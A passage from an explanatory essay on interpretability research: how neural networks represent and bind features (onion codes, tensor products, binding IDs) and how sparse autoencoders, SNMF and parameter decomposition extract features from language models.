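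The obvious linear solution gives each position its own subspace. The largest networks, with 512 or 1,024 numbers in their memory, did this. The smallest, with 48 or 64, used the same direction for a symbol wherever it occurred and marked its position by size. Suppose, to simplify, that each symbol is a tenth as large as the one before. The sequence "b, d, a" then becomes

h = 1·b + 0.1·d + 0.01·a

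To reproduce the sequence b, d, a, the network outputs the largest component, b, and then subtracts it. That leaves d as the largest, and subtracting d leaves a. This is called an onion representation because the network has to peel off each layer to reach the next. It needs only 30 directions for 30 symbols, whereas a separate direction for each symbol in each position would take around 300.

Csordás and colleagues confirmed the scheme by editing the networks' hidden states. In networks with a hidden state of 64 numbers, swapping linear subspaces never produced the intended sequence. Subtracting one symbol's vector and adding another's, with both scaled to the size used for that position, produced it 87% of the time.

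The onion is still a sum of vectors, so in this idealised form it satisfies the formula for linear representation. But it does not satisfy linear accessibility, the second of the two claims that Garg and colleagues separate. "The second symbol is d" and "the first symbol is d" share a direction, so no dot product can determine d's position when the other symbols are unknown.

It is unclear whether large language models contain anything similar. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn onions, since large models pack many features into a limited residual stream, but they did not test any transformers. Onions may be less useful in transformers because they give access to items only in sequence, while attention can look up earlier tokens directly. They also need a wide range of sizes, which Gurnee and colleagues consider a problem for transformers. But the studies of large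 models described above looked for directions, curves and subspaces, so they could easily have missed an onion.

### Amended or refuted

Engels and colleagues divide the linear hypothesis into two claims: activations are sums of features, and each feature is one-dimensional. Their circles contradict only the second claim. They still call these features linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace. The helix and the character count also fit this description, so the hypothesis can accommodate them if directions are replaced with small subspaces and the shapes inside them. The onion, however, refutes the strong hypothesis as a claim about all neural networks, because a trained network relied on information that had no direction of its own. For large models, it only identifies something researchers should check.

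*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, by Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), proposes keeping the directions but looking for them in another space. For each input, they compute a centroid, a vector that measures how much a small change in each entry of a component's input would change the sum of the component's outputs. Suppose a component receives (x₁, x₂) and outputs x₁ if x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise. A probe can read x₂ from the input perfectly, but the centroid is (1, 0) or (0, 0) whatever x₂ is, because the component ignores x₂. The proposal addresses directions that a probe can read but the network does not use. It isn't designed for curves or onions, and most of its evidence comes from image models.

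Nobody knows how common multi-dimensional features are. Engels and colleagues found few that they could interpret, and they cannot say whether such features are rare, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether their method missed them. The known examples are dates, numbers, positions and similar quantities, whose values a researcher can list in advance and fit a curve to. Gurnee and colleagues warn that this is difficult for concepts that are hard to put on a scale.

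## How features combine

A complete list of a network's features would not show how the network combines them. A representation is compositional if its parts and their arrangement determine its content. English sentences are compositional. "The dog chased the duck" and "the duck chased the dog" mean different things because they arrange the same words differently. Composition also lets a speaker who knows 100 adjectives and 1,000 nouns understand 100,000 two-word phrases, including many that nobody has ever used.

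### The argument from systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks, then often called connectionist networks, could not explain this ability. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
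2. The best explanation is that thoughts have parts. Both thoughts contain "John", "loves" and "Mary", and mental processes respond to the arrangement of these parts.
3. The states of a connectionist network have no such parts. Its units only excite or inhibit one another, so it could have a unit for "John loves Mary" and none for "Mary loves John".
4. So connectionist networks do not explain systematicity. If someone builds a network whose states do have parts and arrangements, then those explain the systematicity, and the network is merely the hardware.

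Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that a network could learn only one of the two thoughts as easily as both, which would make systematicity an accident of training. They also pointed out that a set of active units, one for each part of a thought, does not record how the parts are arranged. This is a problem for the obvious objection to step 3, which is that a thought could be a pattern across many such units.

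The concession in step 4 helps interpretability research. If a network does implement parts and arrangements, researchers can describe it in those terms, whatever this implies about human minds.

### Composition and superposition

A network can spread content across many neurons in two ways. Olah (2023) argues in *Distributed Representations* that people often confuse them. His examples come from Simon Thorpe, who in 1989 compared ways for neurons to represent coloured shapes. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, and each neuron is either on or off.

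The simplest code for four colours and four shapes has 16 neurons, one for each coloured shape. A compositional code needs only eight, one for each colour and one for each shape. A green square turns on the "green" and "square" neurons. The most extreme form of superposition needs only four neurons, because four on-off neurons have 16 possible patterns, one for each coloured shape. In general, no neuron or direction in this third code stands for green, so a later layer cannot pick out green things with a linear readout.

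Olah points out that the two strategies draw on the same limited set of patterns. Ten on-off neurons have 1,024 patterns, which is enough for only ten features if the features can occur in any combination. If features never occur together, each needs just one pattern, so 1,024 of them fit. If at most two features are active at once, counting patterns allows up to 44. Sparsity therefore lets a network use both strategies to some extent, because combinations that never occur leave patterns free for more features.

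Only the compositional code makes a network easier to understand, because someone who knows what the eight neurons mean can work out all 16 coloured shapes. The four-neuron code requires a lookup table.

### The binding problem

The compositional code has a flaw that the 16-neuron code lacks. If a scene contains a red square and a blue circle, the neurons for "red", "square", "blue" and "circle" are all on. The same four are on for a blue square and a red circle. Using directions instead of neurons doesn't help, because the order of addition makes no difference:

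red + square + blue + circle = blue + square + red + circle

Recording which property belongs to which object is called binding, and additive composition alone cannot do it.

Paul Smolensky proposed a solution in 1990, which he called the tensor product. In its simplest form, it binds two vectors by multiplying every number in one by every number in the other and arranging the results in a grid. This grid is called the outer product. Let red and square both be (1, 0), and let blue and circle both be (0, 1). Colours and shapes can share vectors here because colours always label the rows of the grid and shapes the columns. A red square then has a 1 in the top left corner and a blue circle has a 1 in the bottom right. Adding the grids for the two objects in each scene gives:

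| | Scene 1: square | Scene 1: circle | Scene 2: square | Scene 2: circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first scene, with the red square and the blue circle, gives the identity matrix, and the second gives its mirror image. A network can find the colour of the square by multiplying the grid by the vector for "square". The result is (1, 0), or red, in the first scene and (0, 1), or blue, in the second.

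With these vectors, the grid has one entry for each coloured shape, just like the 16-neuron code, but it represents colour and shape separately. All red things use the same row, and one rule gives the colour of any shape, even for pairs the network was never trained on. The method also works for longer vectors with no zeros. For sentences, Smolensky binds each word to its role. "John loves Mary" becomes the sum of John bound to "lover" and Mary bound to "loved", while "Mary loves John" swaps the roles.

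This answers step 3 of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument by showing that a network's states can have parts and arrangements, though it does not show that ordinary training produces such states.

The method also takes a lot of space. Binding two vectors of n numbers produces a grid of n² numbers, so a model whose residual stream has 4,096 numbers per position would need almost 17 million for a single grid. Binding three vectors takes n³. Wattenberg and Viégas describe ways to compress the grid back to n numbers, though the parts can then be recovered only approximately. They report mixed evidence on whether trained networks do anything similar. A study of the image and text model CLIP had largely negative results, while another study found signs of tensor products in recurrent networks.

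Wattenberg and Viégas consider another scheme more natural for transformers. To represent the ordered pair (x, y), the network multiplies each vector by its own fixed matrix and adds the results:

r = Ax + By

The matrices A and B label a first and a second slot. If they are suitably different, r differs between (x, y) and (y, x), and it still has only n numbers. An attention layer does something similar when it multiplies information from an earlier token by a matrix and adds the result to the current token's activations. The drawback is that each feature now needs one direction per slot, which causes interference.

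### How language models bind

A language model has an activation for every token, so it doesn't have to squeeze a whole scene into one vector. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied prompts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then ask which city one of them lives in. They propose that the model tags both members of each pair with a binding ID:

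activation at a name = vector for the name + ID vector for its pair

activation at a country = vector for the country + ID vector for its pair

Names and countries have separate sets of ID vectors. To answer a question about where Bob lives, the model looks for the country whose ID vector matches Bob's.

To test this on LLaMA-30b, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second ID vectors by averaging over 500 samples. They then added this difference to the activation for the first country and subtracted it from the activation for the second, which should swap the two tags. Without the intervention, the model was right 99% of the time about the first person and 100% about the second. With it, these figures fell to 0% and 3%, because the model gave each person the other's city. Swapping the tags on the names instead had the same effect. Swapping the tags on both the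 names and the countries should leave the answers unchanged, and accuracy returned to 97% and 99%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

ID vectors estimated from one kind of sentence can work on other kinds. In prompts with three people, where guessing gives 33%, the model scored 88% with ID vectors estimated from the same task, 71% with ones from a task about coloured shapes, and only 47% with ones from short biographies. All sufficiently large models in the two families that Feng and Steinhardt tested used binding IDs, though one question-answering task involved a different mechanism.

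The model composes by addition, but each sum contains only one item and its tag. Two items are bound when the tags at their tokens match, so neither activation alone contains the binding.

This test is easy with only two or three pairs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used lists of up to 20 pairs or triples and found that models combine three ways of looking up an answer. A positional mechanism finds the right group by its place in the list. A lexical mechanism finds the group that contains the word in the question. A reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer word itself.

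To separate these mechanisms, the researchers patched activations between prompts like these:

- Original: "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
- Source of the patch: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

They copied the activation at the last token of the source prompt into the original prompt, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer. If that activation represents "the second group", the answer to the original prompt should now be "jam". If it represents "whatever Ann loves", the answer should be "ale", and if it points to the word "pie", the answer should be "pie". If the patch has no effect, the answer remains "tea".

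In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism dominated for the first and last groups but accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle, where it often pointed to a neighbouring group instead. The other two mechanisms compensated, with their shares depending on the question. For "What does Tim love?", the model can mostly use the lexical mechanism. That is harder for "Who loves tea?", because "Tim" comes before "tea" and attention only covers earlier tokens, so the activation at "Tim" contains nothing about tea. The model then mostly uses a pointer to "Tim". To check that this pointer was not simply the answer itself, the researchers patched in a pointer to a word absent from the original prompt. The model did not output that word, but it did when they patched one layer later, after retrieval.

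Gur-Arieh and colleagues then fitted a formula that adds up the three mechanisms to predict the model's answers after a patch. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula scored 0.95. A version using only position scored 0.44, worse than treating all groups as equally likely. The overall pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, though the researchers fitted the formula to only two of them.

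These models do bind, but unlike a conventional program, they don't look up the tenth pair in a list as reliably as the first. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added up to 10,000 filler tokens between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise. They suggest this may explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

CLIP matches images to captions by comparing one vector for the whole image with one for the text, so this final comparison cannot use separate tokens to bind features to objects. In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) gave CLIP a picture of a red square and a green circle, with the text "a green square". A map of the image regions that most affected the match highlighted both objects, although neither is a green square.

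The researchers attribute binding errors to superposition. Using 500 images of simple shapes, they found neurons that respond to several features, including one that responds to squares, circles and the colour pink. Features that shared more neurons also tended to be closer together in CLIP's output and easier to confuse, but the researchers describe this correlation as weak. They also measured whether CLIP mistakes one feature for another, not whether it attaches the right colour to the wrong shape. And superposition isn't needed to explain binding errors, because even if every colour and shape had its own separate direction, simply adding the directions would lose track of which colour belongs to which shape.

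### How binding could mislead a search for features

If models bind in any of these ways, a researcher who looks for features one direction at a time could find too many or too few. Wattenberg and Viégas illustrate the first problem with a layer that adds information about the previous token to the current one:

new activation = current token + A × previous token

If v is the direction for toxic language, v means that the current word is toxic, and Av means that the previous word was. A sparse autoencoder would probably list these as two unrelated features. Wattenberg and Viégas call them echo features. Echo features may be another reason why the best vector for predicting a behaviour can differ from the best one for controlling it. A probe trained at the last token of a prompt might learn Av, because that token is usually harmless itself. Subtracting Av to make the model less toxic would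 then leave v unchanged.

Conversely, a search may miss some features entirely. If a network binds m features by outer products, it has up to m² directions for pairs. The features "inspiring" and "architecture" might both be common enough to find, while the direction for "inspiring architecture" appears too rarely. Binding IDs pose a different problem because they refer to other tokens and have no content of their own. Wattenberg and Viégas worry that these vectors could be almost random from one text to the next, leaving a search nothing to find. However, binding IDs transferred between tasks in Feng and Steinhardt's experiments, which suggests that they are more stable than that.

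Wattenberg and Viégas say that these arguments are conjectures about idealised networks, and they suggest a test for the one about echo features. If a single matrix matched many of the apparently redundant features in a dictionary to one another, that would be strong evidence of a hidden binding scheme.

### Measuring composition

*Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (Andreas, 2019) defines a score, the tree reconstruction error, for how compositional a network's activations are. The researcher must already know the parts of each input, such as its colour and shape, and must choose a rule for combining the vectors that represent them, such as addition. The procedure then searches for the vectors that best reproduce the activations under this rule. The tree reconstruction error is the average distance between the reproductions and the real activations, and it is zero when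 the activations are perfectly compositional under the chosen rule.

Suppose each activation is a single number: 3 for a red square, 5 for a red circle, 6 for a blue square and 8 for a blue circle. Each activation is then exactly the sum of a color value and a shape value, with red = 1, blue = 4, square = 2 and circle = 4. If the activation for the blue circle were 12, no set of values would fit exactly, and the best set would be off by 1 on average.

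Researchers have to choose the rule for combining parts in advance, because some rule always gives zero error if every input has its own combination of parts, as Andreas proves. That rule may be just a lookup table from pairs of parts to activations. So calling a network compositional means little without saying what kind of combination is allowed.

A low error can also mean that the network represents very little. If every input produced the same activation, addition would fit perfectly. This is roughly why the error was low at the start of training in Andreas's experiment with a small image network. The error then rose, and later fell again.

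Predicting a combination that the researcher has held back is more demanding. In the example above, the first three numbers predict the fourth, because 5 + 6 − 3 = 8. This tests whether the parts carry over to a new case, as systematicity requires.

### New combinations of familiar parts

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) studied when image networks pass such a test. They trained networks to name two properties of an image, such as colour and shape, but showed them only some of the possible pairs. When each property had three values, and each value was shown with two of its three possible partners, the networks were almost perfect on familiar pairs. On new pairs, accuracy fell sharply for at least one property in every dataset. For handwritten digits in various colours, accuracy at naming the digit fell by about 78%.

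More images of the same pairs barely helped. When the researchers used four times as many, accuracy on new pairs was still 60–80% lower than on familiar ones. Showing the networks a greater variety of pairs did help, and the results fell into three broad stages:

| Share of pairs in training | Can a linear probe read the properties? | Are activations sums of parts? | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
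| Up to 10% | Poorly (below 80%) | No | About chance |
| 25–75% | Yes (100%) | Partly | 60–80% |
| Over 75% | Yes | Mostly (over 80% of variance) | Over 90% on most datasets |

The middle row shows that a probe's success does not prove that features combine additively. These probes learned from all the pairs, including those the network had never seen, so they could find the properties wherever the activations encoded them. The network's own classifier learned only from familiar pairs, and what it learned did not fully transfer to the unfamiliar ones.

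Uselis and colleagues also prove that if activations are exact sums of parts, and the vectors for the parts are sufficiently independent, then two examples of each value can be enough. Suppose a network has seen a red circle, a blue circle and a blue triangle, but never a red triangle. Its activation follows from the others:

red circle − blue circle + blue triangle = red triangle

Large pretrained models come close to this for only some properties. Using two examples of each value, the researchers could predict some properties, such as colour in CLIP, with over 90% accuracy on new pairs, but no model reached that accuracy for every property.

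These results partly support Fodor and Pylyshyn. The same kind of network was systematic or not depending on its training data, so the architecture did not guarantee systematicity. But with enough variety in the data, an ordinary network came close to being systematic without built-in compositional structure. That variety is hard to get, because even huge image collections contain few examples of many plausible combinations, such as a melted apple.

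### Why probes and autoencoders fail on new combinations

Like neural networks, the tools researchers use to study them can fail when familiar features occur in a new combination. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) shows that superposition can cause this failure even in a previously perfect probe.

The three directions from the second section, spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane, show how this happens. Suppose a probe must detect whether feature 1 has a strength above 0.5. In the training data, feature 2 occurs with either feature 1 or feature 3, but features 1 and 3 never occur together. The probe vector (1, 0.58) makes no errors on this data. When features 1 and 2 are active, its readout equals the strength of feature 1. When features 2 and 3 are active, its readout is minus the strength of feature 3, so it never exceeds 0.5.

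If feature 1 has strength 0.9 and feature 3 has strength 0.8, the readout is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, which wrongly indicates that feature 1 is weak. In effect, the probe learned to subtract feature 3's strength from feature 1's, which caused no errors as long as the two features were never active together.

As in the earlier example, the activation still determines the right strengths if at most two features are active. Sparse coding finds them by searching, separately for each activation, for a few strengths that reproduce it. If it has the right directions, the result doesn't depend on which features occurred together in the training data. A sparse autoencoder instead calculates the strengths in one step, using an encoder learned from that data, so like the probe, it can come to rely on which features occurred together there.

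Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested these methods on artificial data with 50 to 10,000 features, holding back some combinations. Sparse coding with the true directions was about 97% accurate on the new combinations at every size. In practice, nobody knows the true directions, so they must be learned from data. When sparse coding learned them, it was more accurate than a linear probe on data with up to 500 features (92% versus 83%), but less accurate on data with more features. The sparse autoencoders' output did not consistently improve on the raw activations.

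The autoencoder's main problem was the directions it learned, not its encoder. When the researchers kept those directions but replaced the encoder with a fresh search for each activation, the results hardly improved. Sparse coding also learned the wrong directions at larger sizes. With 5,000 features, their typical cosine similarity to the true directions was only about 0.25, where 1 would be a perfect match. The title's advice to "start coding" therefore depends on learning the right directions, which neither method has managed at scale.

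Sparse coding has shown only a small advantage in real language models so far. On eight text classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, it averaged 95.8%, compared with 95.6% for a linear probe and 94.6% for a sparse autoencoder. These tasks did not test new combinations, because no public benchmark holds back known combinations of concepts in natural text. The failure on new combinations is clear in artificial data, where features are directions by design, but Barin-Pacela and colleagues could not test for it in a language model.

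## How features are extracted from activations

Nobody knows a language model's true directions, so researchers have to extract candidates from the model. Probes are little help because researchers must choose a property before training one. The methods below start from unlabelled activations or weights, and researchers work out afterwards what each unit means.

### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

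A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on another network's activations. They run that other network on a large body of text and record its activation at one layer for every token. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained their largest SAE on activations from 40 billion tokens.

The first half of the SAE, the encoder, gives each latent a strength:

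zᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here x is the activation, wᵢ is the vector that reads latent i, and bᵢ is an offset. Because of the ReLU, a latent with a negative offset stays off unless its readout is large enough. There are usually many more latents than numbers in x.

The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from these strengths:

x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Each dᵢ is a latent's direction, with length one, and c is a fixed vector. Apart from c, this is the formula of the linear representation hypothesis. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

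loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. The second is a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of latents for every token, and there would be little reason to expect any single latent to mean something. The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty without using fewer latents, by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

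For example, an SAE with four latents might receive the activation x = (3, 2, 0.1). Each latent's encoder vector equals its direction, every offset is −0.5, c is zero and λ is 1.

| Latent | Direction | Readout | With offset | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Legs | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| French | (0, 0, 1) | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Bee | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −1.72 | −2.22 | 0 |

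Two latents are active, and the reconstruction is 2.5 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.5 × (0, 1, 0) = (2.5, 1.5, 0). The error is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.51 and the penalty is 4, so the loss is 4.51.

Strengths of 3 and 2 would reconstruct the activation far better, with an error of 0.01. But the penalty would be 5 and the loss 5.01, so training favours the worse reconstruction. This fault, called shrinkage, makes an SAE underestimate how strongly its latents are active.

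### TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka

The offset in the example does two things at once. It turns off "French", whose readout of 0.1 is probably noise, but it also lowers the strengths of "spider" and "legs". Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, separate the two effects with a function called JumpReLU. It sets a readout to zero if it falls below the latent's threshold and otherwise leaves it alone. With a threshold of 0.5 and no offset, the strengths in the example become 3, 2, 0 and 0. The penalty changes too, so that it counts active latents instead of adding up their strengths:

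loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

This loss is harder to train with because moving a threshold slightly doesn't change the count unless a readout crosses it, so ordinary training provides no signal about which way to move the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the readouts close to the threshold to estimate the average effect of moving it.

Gao and colleagues use a simpler remedy, TopK, which keeps the k largest readouts and sets the rest to zero. The loss is the reconstruction error alone, so nothing causes shrinkage, and the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly. With k = 2, the example again gives 3 and 2. But every token gets the same number of latents, however much there is to represent. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies the limit to the average over a batch of tokens instead. With an average of 32 active latents, this method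 reconstructed activations from GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B more accurately than TopK did.

Some latents in large SAEs also die, meaning they stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% could die. They reduced this to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents by initializing the encoder as a copy of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to predict the remaining reconstruction error.

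Matryoshka SAEs, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, are designed to keep general latents from losing part of their meaning to specific ones. Suppose a dictionary has latents for both "animal" and "spider". The sparsest description of a text about spiders may use only "spider", so the "animal" latent comes to mean "animals without their own latent". A Matryoshka SAE nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. The first 1,000 latents might have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then the first 10,000, and so on, and the loss adds up the errors for all these sizes. The small dictionaries need general latents, which makes it harder for specific latents to replace them.

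Better reconstruction does not necessarily mean better features. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK with the same number of active latents, but randomly chosen latents from each were about equally easy to interpret. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly, using one latent for each, without explaining anything.

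Reconstruction scores can also overstate how good an SAE is. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with their SAE's reconstructions, the model recovered 98.2% of its performance by a common measure. That measure compares the SAE with setting the activations to zero, which damages the model so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. By another measure, the altered model predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

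### How a latent gets its label

Training produces latents with numbers but no names, and the usual way to name one is to collect the texts that activate it most strongly and ask a language model what they have in common. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) labelled 36,864 latents for the small model SmolLM2 this way. They ran 1.7 million sentences through the model, took the 16 strongest contexts for each latent, marked the active tokens and asked GPT5-mini for a short description. One latent responds to instructions in software guides, especially the verb "click". The label for another mentions file extensions, abbreviations and the words "eyes, dry, nasal", which is more like a list of the examples than a description of what they share.

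A label that sounds right may still be too broad. Gao and colleagues discuss a latent that responds at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" has perfect recall because it covers every case where the latent responds, but poor precision because it also covers many cases where the latent doesn't. A commonly used automated score depends mostly on recall, so this label scores highly. The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow, because their latents become more specific.

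Researchers therefore score labels in several ways. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3 Opus rate texts that activate a latent from 0 (the label is irrelevant) to 3 (the label clearly identifies the text). This checks whether the concept is present when the latent is active, but the label "stop" would probably pass. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) start from the label instead. They have a language model write five sentences that fit the label and five neutral ones, and measure whether the feature responds more to the first five. A sentence about a bus stop would show that "stop" is a bad label.

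An intruder test evaluates a unit without needing a label for it. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) uses a version in which a language model sees four texts that activate a unit and one that activates a different unit, and has to pick the odd one out. Random guessing is right 20% of the time. A high score shows that the texts that activate a unit have something recognisable in common, even if no one has described it correctly.

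All these tests concern the texts that activate a latent, while steering tests the latent's effect on the output. Shafran and colleagues gave models the prompt "I think that" and amplified one feature at seven strengths, in both directions. Another language model then rated whether the continuations expressed the labelled concept and whether they were fluent. Only the best setting counted, so the score reflects a feature's effect under favourable conditions. In later layers, the labels came from the tokens that each feature makes more likely. This makes the test easier to pass, because the label already describes the effect being tested.

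### Scaling Monosemanticity

Anthropic researchers had extracted interpretable latents from a one-layer model in 2023, but it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported training three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The share of dead latents rose from about 2% in the smallest SAE to 65% in the largest, so the largest had about 12 million working latents.

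One latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, including pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. Others respond to brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure, or to more abstract concepts such as sarcasm, deception and errors in code. Many respond to the same concept in several languages, and some respond both to examples of a concept and to general discussion of it, such as insecure code and texts about security flaws. Steering with such latents changed the model's output in ways that matched the latents' labels.

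This was good evidence that SAEs could find some interpretable directions in a large model. The latents the paper describes in detail are not representative, because the researchers chose ones with simple meanings to make automated scoring more reliable. They acknowledge that their list of features is incomplete and that they have no rigorous way to check whether it captures the model's computations. Rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries, and the latents left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. The researchers also caution that a latent for deception does not show that a model deceives anyone, since a model can represent lying without doing it.

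### Building features from groups of neurons

An SAE learns its directions from scratch, with no requirement that they match any part of the model. Shafran and colleagues instead build features from the neurons of a single MLP layer. They record the neurons' activations in a large table A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and split it into two smaller tables:

A ≈ ZY

Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF) approximates a matrix of activations as the product of two matrices, Z and Y. Each column of Z describes a group of neurons that tend to be active together, and Y gives each group a nonnegative strength at each token. To keep the groups small, the method retains only the largest weights in each column of Z. Multiplying a column by the MLP's output matrix gives the direction that the group writes into the residual stream.

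Shafran and colleagues compared SNMF with SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, mostly using 100 groups per layer. Over 75% of SNMF's groups responded more to sentences that fit their labels than to neutral ones. This result was about as good as that of large public SAEs and better than that of SAEs of the same size trained on the same data. In steering, SNMF beat the SAEs at every layer tested and often matched or beat difference-in-means, which builds a direction by subtracting average activations, as in the probe example in the first section.

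The comparison with public SAEs is not entirely fair. The method covers all the data with only 100 groups, so each group likely represents a broad concept, and steering a model towards a broad concept may be easier than steering it towards a narrow one from a large dictionary. Comparing it with SAEs of equal size removes this advantage, but SAEs normally have thousands of latents. Shafran and colleagues tested at most a few hundred groups and do not know whether the method works with thousands.

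In an experiment on weekdays, SNMF found a core set of neurons that all seven days share, plus a few exclusive to each day. Amplifying the core neurons in GPT-2 Large raised the scores of all seven day names by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying Thursday's exclusive neurons raised the score of "Thursday" by 4.5 and lowered the scores of all other days except Wednesday, which rose by 0.6. The model seems to compose "Thursday" from a general part and a specific one. The specific part was weak for some days, such as Tuesday, whose exclusive neurons raised the score of "Tuesday" by only 0.5.

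### Decomposing the weights instead

SAEs and SNMF both describe activations. The weights compute the step from "spins webs" to "spider", and parameter decomposition is an attempt to find that computation in them.

The method splits each weight matrix W into a sum of simple components:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ

The component uvᵀ measures how far an activation points along v and outputs u scaled by that amount. Suppose v is the direction for "spins webs" and u is the direction for "spider". If an activation has 2 units of "spins webs", the component outputs 2 units of "spider". Researchers in this area call this kind of step in the computation a mechanism.

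The earliest version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used components that each spanned the whole network. It trained them to add up to the original weights while using only a few on each input (*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, 2025). In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) judged this method impractical because it needed a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. Their own method uses the simpler components described above and trains a second network to predict which of them matter for each input.

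*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents the current version of the method, in which the model's output should stay about the same when researchers remove any combination of unimportant components. Removing them all at once would be a weaker test because two components can cancel each other out. Removing both then changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so both should count as important. Checking every combination is impossible, so the training procedure tries random combinations and also searches for the ones that change the output most.

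Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 working components, of which 205 mattered for an average token. With all components switched on, the rebuilt model predicted text as well as the original did after 82% of its training. With only the important ones switched on, it did as well as the original after 8–12% of its training. The components also failed under a long enough search for damaging combinations, although the researchers argue that complete robustness would be undesirable.

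The method seems to avoid the tendency of SAEs to divide features more finely as the dictionary grows. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed eight times as many components, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In the same kind of test, transcoders (which imitate an MLP layer using sparse latents) used nearly all the latents available. Splitting one mechanism into many near-copies would fail the removal test, because switching several copies back on would make the output too large.

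Cao and colleagues applied the method from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* to one weight matrix each in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. Its components scored 20% and 22% on the intruder test, about what guessing would give. Isolating one matrix may disadvantage a method that Bushnaq and colleagues used on all of a model's layers at once, but the result is still poor. It casts doubt on the developers' claim, in a forum post about the paper, that the approach is "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale".

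Cao and colleagues' method scored 62% and 57%. It learns sparse latents for the residual stream, as an SAE does, and uses each latent as the switch for one weight component. It trains the components to reproduce the output of their own matrix, which is a more direct training signal than the output of the whole model. Qwen-3-8B, with about 8 billion parameters, is the largest model that parameter decomposition has been applied to, but only for that one matrix. The largest model that Cao and colleagues decomposed across all layers is GPT-2 small, with 72 matrices and 442,368 components. They also dropped the requirement that researchers can remove unimportant components in any combination, because it had mixed or negative effects in their tests.

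### What each method assumes in advance

An SAE assumes that every activation is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list, each with a positive strength. It describes activations this way even if the model uses circular or onion representations. It also assumes that one readout and a cut-off are enough to find each strength, which may fail on new combinations of features, as the previous section showed. TopK SAEs also assume that every token needs the same number of latents, and Matryoshka SAEs assume that features range from general to specific.

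SNMF assumes that a feature is a small group of neurons in one MLP layer, so it cannot find anything that only attention writes into the residual stream. It also cannot return a circle as a single feature, because it only looks for parts that add together. Engels and colleagues found the days of the week arranged in a circle in GPT-2, whereas SNMF describes them as one shared part plus a specific part for each day. Both descriptions may be accurate.

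Parameter decomposition assumes that a model uses only a small part of its weights on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues take this for granted, reasoning that a network would otherwise have no separable parts to find. Unlike SAEs, parameter decomposition does not require activations to be sums of a few directions. Cao and colleagues reintroduce that requirement, because each of their weight components needs a matching latent in the activations.

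## Whether extracted features belong to the network or to the method

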